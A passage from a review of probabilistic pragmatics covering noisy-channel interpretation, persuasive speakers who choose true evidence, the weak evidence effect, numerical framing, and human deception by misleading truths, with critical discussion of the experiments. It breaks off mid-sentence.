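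The effect is very small at first. Suppose that noise only swaps the two names, that stress takes no extra effort, and that the uncertain speaker thinks it equally likely that Alice went. Stress is then worth exactly twice as much to the informed speaker as to the uncertain one, but with α at 1 the informed speaker uses it 50.6 percent of the time and the uncertain speaker 50.3 percent. Further layers of reasoning amplify this difference, and in Bergen and Goodman's simulations the "only Bob" reading becomes clear with deeper recursion. Listeners may not reason that deeply, since in some web experiments they show little sign of even one layer. The same reasoning explains why "I PASSED the test" suggests that the speaker didn't get top marks. If she knows that she didn't, she has more reason to prevent the listener from hearing "aced".

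Bergen and Goodman present all this as theory. Their results are computer simulations, and they support them with intuitions about examples rather than experiments.

Later citations sometimes credit the noise model to *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen et al., journal version 2016). That paper models a listener who hears the utterance perfectly but doesn't know exactly which meanings the speaker attaches to the words, and infers them together with the facts. The model explains, for example, why a long-winded expression tends to suggest an unusual situation. In the equations, T is uncertain, whereas the noise model keeps T fixed and makes the channel unreliable. Bergen's doctoral thesis, *Joint inference in pragmatic reasoning* (2016), contains both models in separate parts, which may have contributed to the mix-up.

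### Do listeners correct for error?

Experiments have tested the decoding rule much more thoroughly than the strategic layers that Bergen and Goodman added to it. In the 2013 experiments, participants read sentences and answered questions such as "Did the daughter receive something?" Bader and Meng (2025) restate the main figures in *Constraints on Exchange Edits During Noisy‐Channel Inference*. Participants answered literally about 50 percent of the time for sentences like "The mother gave the candle the daughter", and about 60 percent for sentences like "The mother gave the daughter to the candle", where the speaker would have had to insert "to" by mistake. Almost all their answers were literal when the sentences made sense, and nearly all were literal for sentences like "The ball kicked the girl", as the rule predicts when two words would have to be missing.

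Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi also varied the number of errors and the proportion of odd sentences separately. Participants relied less on a sentence's literal meaning when the surrounding sentences contained more errors, and relied on it more when more of the sentences had odd meanings, presumably because an odd sentence was then less likely to be a slip. The second result could have had other causes, since the experiments differed in length and different people saw different proportions of odd sentences. Chen, Washington and Gibson (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Semantic Knowledge in Noisy Channel Interpretation*, controlled for both problems and found the same effect. An atlas of replications kept by FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one attempt to repeat the 2013 study, which succeeded.

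Some psychologists instead attribute non-literal answers to quick, approximate reading, or to what people do with a sentence after understanding it correctly. Fang (2023) argues in the master's thesis *Alternative theories to (and evidence for) Gibson et al. (2013)’s Noisy-Channel Inference* that the original results do not reflect noisy-channel inference.

Bader and Meng's own experiments show that people consider some errors and ignore others. In German, the articles "der" and "den" can show who did what to whom, so "Den Gärtner hat der Salat gegossen" means that the lettuce watered the gardener, although the gardener comes first. Swapping the articles produces a sensible sentence in the usual word order. In the first experiment, with 48 people, accuracy was 99.2 percent on ordinary sentences and about 26 percentage points lower on sentences like this one. When the lettuce came first, swapping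 the articles would also have produced a sensible sentence, but in a much rarer word order, and participants seldom gave the non-literal answer. Swapping the two nouns would have repaired both sentences equally well, so participants apparently didn't consider that error.

But when Bader and Meng asked people to correct such sentences, the participants often swapped the nouns. Bader and Meng suggest that the two tasks lead people to assign different prior probabilities to odd sentences. This may be right, but a prior that changes with the task makes the theory harder to refute.

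A stricter test compares the errors that listeners infer with those that speakers actually make. Qian and Levy (2026), in *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics*, used sentences such as "The gift for the kids are hidden under the bed." The writer may have meant "is" or "gifts". They asked 99 people to correct such sentences, then repeated the task with 120 people who could leave a sentence unchanged.

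Participants strongly preferred to change the verb. If they had looked for the smallest error, they would have been at least as willing to add one letter to "gift". But speakers get the verb wrong more often than the noun. Qian and Levy inferred from the corrections how likely participants thought each error was, and these estimates closely matched error rates in three language production experiments. The corrections also depended on which meaning participants expected from the rest of the sentence. In "The rug under the chairs are handmade", for example, the writer more likely meant one rug than several.

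The study's estimates of how heavily people weigh the prior are less convincing than the match it found between inferred and actual errors. In Qian and Levy's model, a weight of 1 means that people use the prior exactly as Bayes' rule requires. When the prior came from the ratings of 14 people, the estimated weight was about 4.1, which suggests that people rely on the prior far too much. When it came from GPT-2, an early language model, the estimate was about 0.56, which suggests that they rely on it too little.

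### Learning how a particular speaker errs

If listeners reason about noise, they should expect more of it from some speakers than from others. Gibson, Tan and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, had two men each record odd sentences with and without a strong foreign accent, so a difference between the men's voices could not explain the result. They ran three experiments, then repeated them with some sensible sentences added, and analysed data from 1,647 people in all. The table shows how often listeners took the odd sentences literally, as a simple average over the two speakers.

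| Sentence heard | No accent | Accent | No accent, repeated | Accent, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother gave the candle the daughter | 57% | 37% | 52% | 44% |
| The mother gave the daughter to the candle | 77% | 60% | 72% | 61% |
| The businessman benefited the tax law | 75% | 59% | 69% | 59% |
| The tax law benefited from the businessman | 88% | 74% | 86% | 79% |
| The ball kicked the girl | 95% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
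| The girl was kicked by the ball | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |

A foreign accent made listeners more likely to correct an odd sentence when one small word could explain the oddity, but it made no reliable difference when the repair needed two. Literal readings fell by about 14 to 20 percentage points in the first set of experiments and about 7 to 11 in the second, so the effect seems real but its size is uncertain. A separate group wrote down what they heard and rarely made errors that could have affected the result, so mishearing alone does not explain the effect. Gibson and colleagues point out that this willingness to correct can help someone who is bluffing. If a guest with a foreign accent says something wrong at a party, the other guests may take it for a badly worded version of something right.

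Listeners also learn which mistakes to expect. In *Comprehenders Model the Nature of Noise in the Environment*, Ryskin, Futrell and colleagues told people they were reading transcripts of someone's speech and asked them to correct anything the speaker hadn't intended. One group saw many sentences with two words swapped, such as "in the time of nick". Other groups saw sentences with missing words, extra words, a mixture of errors or no errors. Participants who had seen swaps were more likely than those who had seen a mixture to repair a new sentence by swapping words. This happened in a first experiment with 293 people and a second with 880.

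The results for other errors were less consistent. Participants who had seen missing words inferred significantly more missing words only in the larger experiment, and those who had seen extra words never inferred significantly more extra words. The experiments provide good evidence that people learn more than an overall error rate, but not that they learn every type of error equally well.

Recordings of brain activity support the same conclusion. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) describes an experiment by Sendy Caffarra and Clara Martin in which Spanish listeners heard grammatical errors from native speakers and from British speakers of Spanish. English speakers often give a Spanish noun an article of the wrong gender, but they seldom use a plural article with a singular noun. When native speakers made either error, listeners showed a brain response that researchers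 associate with repairing a sentence. When British speakers made the errors, this response was absent after the gender error but still appeared, somewhat later, after the plural error.

Listeners also draw weaker implicatures when they expect the speaker to make errors. Normally, a listener who hears "pick up the tall cup" assumes that there is a shorter cup as well. Wu and Cai report that people showed no sign of this inference when they had heard the speaker misname objects and add needless descriptions, and believed the speaker had an impairment affecting language. RSA can represent such a listener as one who assigns the speaker a lower α. If the speaker often chooses words badly, the listener can infer little about the other cups from the word "tall".

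In another experiment that Wu and Cai describe, a speaker looked into a refrigerator and mentioned the bananas and apples but not the pears. When participants explained the omission, they attributed it to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often for a non-native speaker as for a native one. The responses show that people consider unwillingness as an explanation, but a noise model does not represent it.

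### Errors have no direction

Wu and Cai's model gives each conversational partner one parameter for how reliably their words match their meaning, one for how much they know, and one for aspects of identity such as age, dialect and social role. A listener with this model can distinguish a clumsy speaker from an ignorant one. Neither this model nor Bergen and Goodman's N(h | u) has a separate term for what the speaker wants the listener to believe.

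Suppose a dealer selling a car says that all its parts are original when only some are. A noise model can treat this as a slip, and after a few such slips the listener can learn that this dealer often says "all" for "some". Now suppose the same dealer is buying a car whose parts are all original, and says that only some are. The two errors run in opposite directions but both favour the dealer, whereas N(h | u) gives the same chance of turning one word into another regardless of what the speaker stands to gain. A listener could raise the noise rate in both directions and conclude that the dealer is careless. To represent the pattern as self-interest, and to compare error with motive as explanations of the same statement, the model needs a speaker whose utility depends on what she wants others to believe.

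## Speakers who choose true evidence to persuade

A dealer who wants to sell a car doesn't have to say anything false. She can show the buyer her most flattering document and leave the rest in a drawer. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect*, represent such a speaker by adding one term to the standard utility. Let G be the conclusion she wants the listener to reach, and let L0(G | u) be the total probability that L0 gives to the states in which G is true. Leaving out costs, her utility is

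U(u; s, G) = log L0(s | u) + β × log L0(G | u)

The first term comes from the cooperative speaker model. The second rewards the speaker for making L0 believe G, whether or not G is true. The persuasion weight, β (beta), sets how much she values that belief relative to the truth. When β is 0, the model reduces to the standard one, and when β is 1, the two goals count equally. The first term rules out false utterances however large β is, so she persuades by choosing among true ones.

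Researchers had already modelled politeness by adding a social goal to the speaker's utility. Barnett and colleagues note that Vignero independently proposed a similar formula to explain how speakers stretch the truth with words such as "possibly" and "probably".

The pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule as before, but now reasons about a persuasive speaker:

L1(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S1(u | s, G, β)

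This listener already knows what the speaker wants and how much she wants it. If G is true, she probably has strong evidence for it and will show it. If G is false, weak evidence may be the best she has. She can therefore be more likely to present weak evidence when G is false than when it is true, in which case L1 treats it as evidence against G. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a prosecutor who calls a single witness with circumstantial evidence, which leaves the juror more inclined to think the defendant is innocent.

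### When favourable evidence backfires

Suppose the dealer has two documents about the car. Each is equally likely to be worth +2, +1, −1 or −2, and she wants the buyer to believe that their sum is greater than zero. This is true of six of the 16 possible pairs, so the buyer initially gives it a probability of 0.375. He then sees one document, worth +1.

If he drew it at random, the other document is equally likely to have any of the four values. The total is positive if that value is +2 or +1, so his belief rises to 0.5. But suppose the dealer always shows the better document. The hidden one can't be +2, because she would have shown it instead. Five pairs have +1 as their highest value: one has a second +1, two have a −1 and two have a −2. Only the pair with two +1s has a positive total, so the buyer's belief falls to 0.2.

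A dealer with a moderate β sometimes shows the worse document. Each document reveals one value and leaves the other unknown, so the truth term is the same for both and only the persuasion term affects her choice. She shows each document with probability proportional to L0(G | u) raised to α × β. The table gives the buyer's belief in her claim when α = 1.

| Document shown | Random choice (β = 0) | β = 1 | β = 2 | Always the better one |
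|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| +1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| −1 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |

A +1 counts against the claim once β exceeds about 0.5, but a +2 always supports it because the dealer could not have shown anything stronger.

Choosing which document to show gives her an overall advantage only if the buyer ignores that she chose it. If she always shows the better document and he treats it as a random draw, his belief in her claim averages 0.53 over the 16 pairs, although the claim is true in only 6 of them (0.375). If he takes her choice into account, his belief averages exactly 0.375.

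Readers can draw a similar inference from the faint praise in Grice's reference letter. Barnett and colleagues cite an earlier Bayesian model of faint praise by Harris, Corner and Hahn. In that model, the missing praise counts against the candidate only if the writer was in a position to know of something better.

### The Stick Contest

Barnett and colleagues tested the inference with a game they call the Stick Contest. Two contestants can see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long. A judge, who can't see them, has to decide whether their average length is more or less than 5 inches. One contestant wins money if the judge says "longer", the other if the judge says "shorter", and each may reveal one stick. The judge knows all this. The game uses sticks because everyone can tell how strong the evidence is and how strong it could have been, which is rarely true of verbal arguments.

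Participants first took the contestants' perspective and said which stick each contestant would show first, given sticks of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches. They then acted as judge, saw one stick from one contestant, and marked their belief on a slider. Most of the analysis concerns this first judgment, on a scale where 100 means certainty that the contestant's claim is true and 50 is neutral.

Of the 723 people who passed the attention checks, 485 (67 percent) had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When they saw a weak stick, only an inch on the favourable side of the midpoint, their average belief in the claim was 34.7, compared with 50.1 for the rest of the sample. One participant in the first group explained that "the blue would have shown a longer one if it was there".

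Barnett and colleagues preregistered this experiment, which repeated one from 2020 with 708 people. In the earlier version, 60 percent expected the strongest stick, and weak evidence left those people at 37.5. The basic pattern therefore seems reliable. There was also a hint of it in the second round. After the other contestant replied with a 4-inch stick, people who had seen a 7-inch one became slightly more confident that the average was long.

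The model's simulations show the same pattern. When β is zero, no favourable stick backfires. As β grows, longer sticks begin to backfire, and at a β of 100 even an 8-inch stick lowers the listener's belief in "longer", because it implies that there is no 9-inch stick. Linglib's *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* contains a computer-checked proof for a smaller contest, with three sticks of different lengths, each from 1 to 5 inches, and a midpoint of 3. The prior probability of "longer" is 0.4. A 4-inch stick raises it to 0.5 for the literal listener but lowers it to about 0.35 for the pragmatic listener when β is 2.

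### How much the model comparison adds

An older theory explains the same effect without any reasoning about speakers. On this view, people compare new evidence with a reference point and move their belief up or down according to the difference:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of evidence − reference point)

If the reference point is neutral, favourable evidence can never lower belief. McKenzie, Lee and Chen proposed in 2002 that people instead compare evidence with a minimum acceptable strength, so favourable evidence weaker than that can lower belief. Barnett and colleagues fitted models with each reference point, along with several versions of RSA, to the judges' answers. The table shows the main scores on WAIC, a measure of fit that penalises flexible models, where lower scores are better.

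| Model | WAIC | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustment from a neutral point | 57.7 | 9.9 |
| Adjustment from a minimum acceptable strength | −13.3 | 9.6 |
| RSA, everyone pragmatic | −13.3 | 9.5 |
| RSA, mix of literal and pragmatic listeners set by expectations | −16.4 | 9.1 |
| The same, with a further layer of reasoning | −18.3 | 8.9 |

The simple RSA model fits as well as the minimum-strength theory. RSA fits better only when it is given what participants said in the contestant phase, and then by about 3 points, with standard errors of about 9 on each score. The further layer also gives no advantage on a second measure of fit.

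The comparison is also uneven, because Barnett and colleagues didn't fit a minimum-strength model that could use the same information. Someone who expects the strongest stick might set a higher minimum. Barnett and colleagues accept that reasoning about sources could supply the reference point in such a theory. The difference between the two groups of participants is therefore much better evidence for the pragmatic account than the ranking of the models is.

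In the RSA model that uses participants' expectations, the best estimate of β is 2.26. Contestants have to show a real stick, and Barnett and colleagues treat every stick as equally informative about the full set, so the truth term has no effect on which stick a contestant chooses. Only the product of α and β matters, and 2.26 is an estimate of that product. It therefore doesn't show that people think contestants value winning more than twice as much as the truth. The experiment can show that participants expected biased choices, but not how a speaker weighs persuasion against truth.

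The fitted model also shifts every answer down by about 11 points to allow for how people use a slider. This adjustment explains some of the predicted fall below 50, but because it is the same for everyone, it can't explain the gap of about 15 points between the groups.

### Who expected the strongest stick?

Participants sorted themselves into the two groups, so something other than their expectations could have caused the difference. People who paid less attention might have both chosen an odd stick and judged carelessly. Barnett and colleagues found few signs of this. For example, 97 percent of the first group and 96 percent of the second gave a final verdict that agreed with their own estimate of the average length. These figures were 89 and 86 percent in a stricter check that also used their guesses about the hidden sticks.

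Participants also always played the contestant before the judge, so planning how to win may have made them unusually ready to think about contestants' tactics when judging. Barnett and colleagues say they do not claim that such reasoning is spontaneous. A stronger test of cause and effect would train some judges on contestants who lead with their best stick and others on contestants who don't.

It is also doubtful that the second group was literal. The model that uses expectations describes participants who expected neither the strongest nor the second-strongest stick as almost entirely literal listeners. But some people in the wider group said that a contestant should avoid the extremes to gain the judge's trust, and one judge suspected a bluff. These participants may have been reasoning about a listener who might grow suspicious, rather than interpreting the sticks literally.

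### Can evidence backfire without a persuader?

In 2011, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman of Brown University argued that the weak evidence effect has nothing to do with a speaker's motives. The forum post *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* reproduces their abstract and describes one of their questions, which asked participants to estimate the chance that hybrid and electric cars would make up at least a fifth of the American fleet in 2025. Those who first read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers gave lower estimates than those who did not. Yet other people, shown only the sentence about the credit, rated it as favourable evidence.

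The effect also appeared when people could win money. *The "Weak Evidence Effect"* (Scharfenberg, 2011) describes an experiment with 98 people about a month before the 2010 congressional elections. Some read that the Denver Post had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close Colorado race, and others read only that elections were coming. According to Brown University (2011), participants could take a certain $10 or gamble on getting $30 if the Republicans won the House. Those who read about the endorsement were less willing to gamble. In a similar experiment, people who learned of a 30-minute power cut were less likely to bet that the milk in a fridge would spoil.

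Fernbach (2011), in *Dr. Philip Fernbach, Brown University*, a piece for the radio station WAMC, attributes this to people predicting an outcome from whatever cause comes to mind most easily. A weak cause that someone has just mentioned keeps them from thinking of better ones. For example, a reader thinking about one newspaper's endorsement may forget the larger reasons to expect a Republican victory. According to the abstract of the 2011 article, the second experiment ruled out the pragmatic explanation, in which people take weak evidence to imply that there is nothing stronger.

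Several readers of the forum post disagreed. One argued that people who make a claim usually give their best evidence for it, so weak evidence is a good reason to lower one's belief. Another suggested that the $250 credit was itself a bad sign, since it showed only token support in Congress.

The Stick Contest does not settle the matter, because it did not repeat the 2011 experiments. Barnett and colleagues accept that explanations with and without a speaker can both account for the basic effect, and argue that researchers should ask when it occurs. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the pragmatic inference never matters, because a tendency to overlook other causes does not explain why weak sticks backfire mainly among people who expected the strongest ones. The reply is less convincing for the milk, where nobody has an obvious interest in persuading anyone that it will spoil. Weak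 evidence probably backfires for more than one reason, and the RSA model covers cases where people think someone chose it to persuade them.

### When there are too many reasons

A persuader can also arouse suspicion by giving too many reasons. In *The lady doth protest too much!*, Pulapura, Rohde and colleagues examine how listeners respond to someone who gives four good reasons for ordering a takeaway. In a simple Bayesian model, each good reason should raise the listener's approval, or at least not lower it. But giving reasons takes effort, and a speaker who expects agreement has little need to give them, so the listener may wonder what objection she had in mind.

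In their model, the speaker wants the listener to believe that her action is good enough, and G now stands for that belief. She can give her reasons or leave them out. Her utility is log L0(G | u) − C(u), the persuasion term minus the cost of the utterance, with no separate term for truth. How much she gains by giving reasons depends on what the listener already thought, so L1 infers from her choice which opinion she expected him to hold.

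As an invented example, suppose a sympathetic listener starts with a probability of 0.9 that the action is fine, and a sceptical one starts with 0.3. The speaker's reasons multiply the odds by four, raising these probabilities to about 0.97 and 0.63. If giving reasons lowers the speaker's utility by 0.4 and α is 5, she will give them to a sympathetic listener about 17 percent of the time and to a sceptical one about 85 percent. Now suppose a listener initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to expect a sympathetic or a sceptical audience. After hearing the reasons, the listener will assign a probability of about 0.84 to the speaker having expected a sceptic.

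The effect on his own approval depends on how much weight he gives her expectation. In the model of Pulapura and colleagues, he mixes two judgments, one starting from his original opinion and the other from the opinion she seems to have expected. If his original approval was 0.9, the two judgments are about 0.97 and 0.73, so the reasons lower his approval if he gives her expectation a weight above about 0.3 and raise it if he gives it less.

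In the experiment, sixty participants read text messages in which a character told a friend about something she had done, giving either no reasons or four. Some actions were trivial, such as ordering takeaway food, and she gave any reasons unprompted. Others were serious, such as moving to a new flat, and the friend had hinted that he wanted to know more. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how favourably the speaker had expected her friend to feel and how favourably he would feel now.

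For trivial actions, giving reasons roughly halved the odds of a higher rating on the first question. Participants took the needless reasons as a sign that the speaker had expected disapproval. The effect disappeared for serious actions. On the second question, reasons raised approval of serious actions but made no clear difference to approval of trivial ones.

The experiment supports the inference about what the speaker expected, but not the more striking prediction that extra reasons can leave her worse off. Pulapura and colleagues suggest that suspicion may have cancelled out the persuasive force of the reasons for trivial actions. Those reasons may also have been weaker to begin with, since nobody had measured the strength of each set separately. In the serious cases, the stakes were higher and the friend had prompted the explanation, so it is unclear which of these differences removed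 the suspicion. Pulapura and colleagues state in a shorter report of the same experiment that the inference does weaken the reasons, but these ratings cannot establish that.

The comparison between no reasons and four may also have missed a backfire effect. If people find a bare announcement too short, one or two reasons could work best, and four could work less well than that but no worse than none. Pulapura and colleagues propose testing a range of lengths. They also point out that listeners may excuse a speaker who always talks a lot, and that two participants detected a different motive, a wish to look virtuous.

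### Choosing numbers to argue a case

A persuasive speaker who settles on a single fact still has to put it into words. Cummins and Franke (2021), in *Rational Interpretation of Numerical Quantity in Argumentative Contexts*, study this choice for numbers. They measure the strength of an utterance as an argument for G by

strength(u, G) = log [P(u is true | G) ÷ P(u is true | not G)]

The measure, which they take from the linguist Arthur Merin, is positive if u is more likely to be true when G is true than when G is false. For a given prior, it ranks utterances in the same order as L0(G | u), so it would lead a speaker to the same choices as the persuasion term in Barnett and colleagues' utility.

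Suppose a conference will succeed only if more than 120 people attend, and attendance is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200. If the conference is going to fail, "more than 100" has a 1 in 6 chance of being true and "more than 110" has a 1 in 12 chance. If it is going to succeed, both are certain to be true. Using base-10 logarithms, their strengths are 0.78 and 1.08, so "more than 110" seems to be the better argument. (Cummins and Franke print 1.04 for the second strength, apparently by mistake.)

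But listeners also tend to infer an upper limit. "More than 110" suggests that the speaker is counting in tens and would have said "more than 120" if that were true. Cummins and Franke therefore replace "u is true" in the formula with "u is true and suggests nothing false". They assume for illustration that 90 percent of the time listeners take "more than 100" to mean at most 150, and "more than 110" to mean at most 120. The strength of "more than 100" then falls to 0.42 and that of "more than 110" to 0.08, so the rounder, vaguer phrase becomes the better argument. Real listeners may not behave this way. Cummins and Franke cite one study in which people associated lower values with "more than 110" than with "more than 100", and another whose results appear to conflict with it.

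Unusually specific numbers carry a similar risk. A newspaper article said that a telescope, if restored, would be one of the 19 largest in the world. This claim is stronger than "one of the 20 largest", but it may lead readers to conclude that the telescope would rank exactly 19th.

Cummins and Franke suggest that a listener who knows the speaker has searched for her best argument should raise his belief in G only if her statement is stronger than anything she could probably have said if G were false. Their example is a 2018 headline reporting that one in four Oxford colleges had failed to admit a single black British student each year between 2015 and 2017. A sceptical reader would ask whether this is worse than the worst figure someone could have found in the records of a university with fair admissions.

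The test is too harsh when applied rigidly. In the two-document example, the dealer can show a +2 in two of the ten pairs that add up to zero or less, so a buyer who accepted only evidence that no false claim could have would dismiss the +2. L1 instead compares how often each kind of pair would produce a +2, and its belief rises to 0.71. Cummins and Franke acknowledge that scepticism stops being rational at some point, but don't say where.

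Cummins and Franke compared their account with what British universities said about the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment of research quality. The results could be used to rank universities in several ways, including by average grade and by research power, which is the average grade multiplied by the number of staff whose work the university submitted. Cummins and Franke examined statements from 39 of the 40 institutions with the highest average grades.

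As predicted, the universities chose their numbers carefully. All ten claims that a university was in the "top N" overall used a round number for N. Cardiff, sixth by average grade, reached the top five by leaving out a cancer research institute that is not a university. Universities also tended to emphasise whichever ranking placed them higher, average grade or research power. Of the 19 that did better on average grade, nine mentioned it and none mentioned research power. Of the 19 that did better on research power, 11 gave it priority, and eight of those left out average grade.

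The third prediction was that universities would avoid claims their weaker rivals could also make, and it failed. Several boasted of having "world-leading" research, although 151 of the 154 institutions in the assessment could have said the same. Newcastle announced that the "vast majority" of its research was in the top two categories. The figure was 79 percent, which ranked the university 34th. The press officers may have been careless or expected a trusting audience. Cummins and Franke find it plausible that the press officers were relying on readers not to know how common such results were.

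Press releases show how speakers described the results they had, but not how they would have described other results. Laboratory experiments can vary both the facts and the speaker's goal. Linglib's *Argumentative Framing* summarises later experiments by Macuch Silva and colleagues (2024), in which people's choice of quantity words depended on whether they had to make results look good or bad, and on how difficult the facts made that task.

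The weak claims are a problem for any listener who assumes that persuaders always use their best evidence. Exeter's statement that it had world-leading research in every unit it submitted was weak evidence of quality, because most institutions could say the same. Yet Exeter's research was well above average, so a reader who assumed the university had nothing better to say would have judged it too harshly. Cummins and Franke estimate that 20 or more universities might convince a trusting reader that they belonged in the top ten, while perhaps only ten could convince a fully sceptical reader that they belonged in the top 20. Giving the persuader a lower α, as for the error-prone speakers discussed earlier, makes L1 less suspicious of a weak argument. But the listener then has to estimate the persuader's skill as well as her bias, and in the Stick Contest the two could not be distinguished.

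## Misleading with true statements

A persuasive speaker can report only the facts that suit her. She can also mislead through what a true statement implies, as when she says that Alex ate "some" of the cookies when Alex ate them all. To plan this, she has to foresee that the listener will infer "not all". The literal listener, L0, doesn't make that inference, so she must be reasoning about the pragmatic listener, L1.

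### The gain from a false implicature

Let G be the conclusion "not all". If the speaker cares only about G but won't say anything false, her utility is

U(u; s, G) = log T(u, s) + log L1(G | u)

When Alex has eaten everything, "some" and "all" are both true. She says "some" because "all" would reduce the probability of G to zero. In the example with three equally likely states, G starts at 2/3, because it covers both "none" and "some but not all". Hearing "some" lowers a literal listener's belief in G to 1/2, which is closer to the truth, so with him she would do better to say nothing. L1's belief instead rises to 3/4 (for α = 1) or 17/18 (for α = 4), as calculated earlier. The implicature therefore raises belief in G by 0.25 or 0.44 compared with the literal meaning alone.

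The gain depends on L1's assumption that she is helpful. A listener who knows what she wants expects her to say "some" whenever Alex has eaten everything. He also expects it whenever Alex has left a few, since any truthful speaker must say it then. "Some" is therefore equally likely in both states, so the gain disappears and his belief in G is 1/2, as if he had taken her literally.

Saying "some" becomes less effective for the speaker well before the listener is certain of her motive. Suppose he assigns probability p to her wanting him to believe G and probability 1 − p to her being helpful, with α = 1. After she says "some", his belief in G is 3/(4 + 2p), which is below his prior of 2/3 when p exceeds 1/4. She then does better by saying nothing, provided he doesn't read anything into her silence.

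### Misleading a trusting opponent

Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous (2019), in *Strategies of Deception*, tested whether people use implicatures in this way. They recruited 103 people online to play a card game as the sender. Each round had two cards with pictures of objects. One card had a green border and the other a red border. A guesser saw the cards without their borders and had to find the green one. The sender helped or hindered the guesser by completing the sentence "The green card is the card where ..." with one of three endings. One ending described the green card and another described the red card. The third was uninformative because it was true of both cards or of neither.

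In rounds with "all" or "none", a sender who described the red card was lying. In the other rounds, both descriptions were literally true of both cards, and each was linked to a single card only by implicature. Suppose all the objects on the green card are keys, but only some on the red card are. "Some of the objects are keys" is true of the green card, yet it suggests the red one. Other rounds used numbers, as in "five of the objects are blue", or a contrast that depended on the picture. For instance, "all of the objects in the top row are kites" suggests that the objects in the other row are not.

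Senders earned a bonus when the guesser picked the green card in a cooperative version, or the red card in two competitive versions. They believed the guesser was a real person who knew whether they were on his side, but a computer made his choices. In 18 practice rounds, which used only "all" or "none", one competitive guesser trusted every description and the other always picked the opposite card. The best strategy was therefore to describe the red card to the trusting guesser and, as a double bluff, the green card to the contrary one.

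The main analysis covers 70 people who had followed the best strategy in at least half of the practice rounds and passed a later attention check. In all three versions, they chose the winning description more often than any other. They did so most reliably when cooperating. They were also somewhat more reliable against the contrary guesser than against the trusting one, perhaps because a double bluff only requires describing the card they are already looking at.

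Participants were generally less reliable with "some" and with the picture-based contrasts than with "all" and "none". The exceptions were among 25 people whose answers in a separate task suggested that they expected their partner to draw implicatures. Against the trusting guesser, these people showed no clear difference between misleading with a true description and lying. This is weak evidence that the two are equally easy, because the 25 were spread over three versions of the game. It also doesn't show which method people prefer, because each round had only one ending that pointed to the red card, which was either a lie or a misleading truth.

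Numbers behaved like "all" and "none" throughout. Franke and colleagues take this as a sign that "five" literally means exactly five. If so, someone who says "five" when there are six is lying, and a modeller should put the exact meaning into T. Goodman and Stuhlmüller assumed the opposite in their model of the partly informed speaker, where "one" means "at least one". An experiment by Weissman and Terkourafi gives the exact meaning some support, because people clearly counted false number implicatures as lies but were undecided about "some".

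Franke and colleagues analysed the choices with a statistical regression and did not fit an RSA model to them. They reason about the game using levels of strategic thinking, in which a level-0 listener believes what he hears and a player at each higher level responds as well as possible to someone one level below. The results broadly match this scheme, and they also match a speaker who plans for L1. But the match is partly due to the selection of participants. Of the 64 people in the competitive versions, 26 did not meet the practice criterion, and their later choices showed no clear pattern. Some may not have understood the game. Franke and colleagues acknowledge that others may have varied their messages deliberately to hide their strategy. Game theory recommends uninformative messages when interests are completely opposed.

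### Suspicion and evasion

In an earlier game, deceivers could either lie or give unhelpful truths. Montague, Navarro and colleagues (2011), in *To catch a liar*, paired students as learner and informant. The learner searched for a rectangle hidden in a blank field, while the informant could see the rectangle and gave hints by marking a point as inside or outside it. The learner had five chances per field to ask for a hint or test a point without help, and knew that the informant might be helpful or deceptive. Each pair played 20 fields.

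Deceptive informants lied in 41 percent of their hints, compared with 7 percent for helpful ones. Another 31 percent of their hints were true but marked points well outside the rectangle. Such a hint can mislead because a helpful informant would mark a point near the edge. Lies were more common than these distant true points, so the article's conclusion that deceivers mislead more often than they lie holds only if every true hint counts as misleading. The evidence of harm is also stronger for lies. Learners who received a higher proportion of lies drew less accurate rectangles (r = 0.40), while the correlation for distant true points was not statistically significant (r = 0.23).

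Learners recognised the deceivers fairly well. On a scale from 1 (extremely deceptive) to 21 (extremely helpful), they rated deceptive informants 9.5 on average and helpful ones 16.6. Learners who never tested a hint distinguished the two about as well as those who did. They may have noticed that helpful informants tended to mark corners and deceptive ones tended not to. A deceiver who avoids lies can therefore still be detected because his hints are less useful than they could have been.

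Outside such games, people seem more reluctant to lie. In *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017) asked 96 psychology students what they would say in seven awkward situations. In one, a man with a history of gambling problems comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 at other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The students chose between the truth, two lies, two uninformative replies and two misleading ones, such as "I won $2000 playing Poker". They told the truth 37 percent of the time, misled 37 percent, gave an uninformative reply 15 percent and lied only 10 percent. Their replies had no real consequences for them, so the figures may overstate how honest they would be in practice.

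If the man wants to hide the truth, he can make a remark about dinner, which gives his wife no useful facts but obviously avoids her question. The poker story sounds more cooperative, though it admits that he gambled. Ransom and colleagues therefore expected deceivers to mislead when the listener is trusting, and to say little when the listener is suspicious or the misleading truth reveals too much.

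One study of misleading with true statements used a game in which a pirate and an explorer look at four treasure maps. Only the pirate knows which map is genuine, and she must give the explorer a truthful hint by marking a few places where there is treasure. One possible hint rules out every map but the genuine one, and another fits all four maps and favours none. The misleading hint resembles a false map, but it may rule out none, one or two of the four.

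In the first experiment, 120 students played the pirate. They chose the misleading hint less often when it ruled out more maps, as expected. Participants learned that the explorer's hint came from a random member of a crew of six, and that the explorer knew how many of the six were deceivers. The number of deceivers made no detectable difference to the hints they chose, even when it was five. The second experiment, with 76 people after exclusions, told participants whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. They misled much more often when he expected a teammate, and gave the uninformative hint more often when he expected an opponent. So people do adjust to suspicion, but perhaps only when they are told about it directly.

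Ransom and colleagues explain the pattern with a relative of the RSA speaker. If h is the true map and x the hint, then

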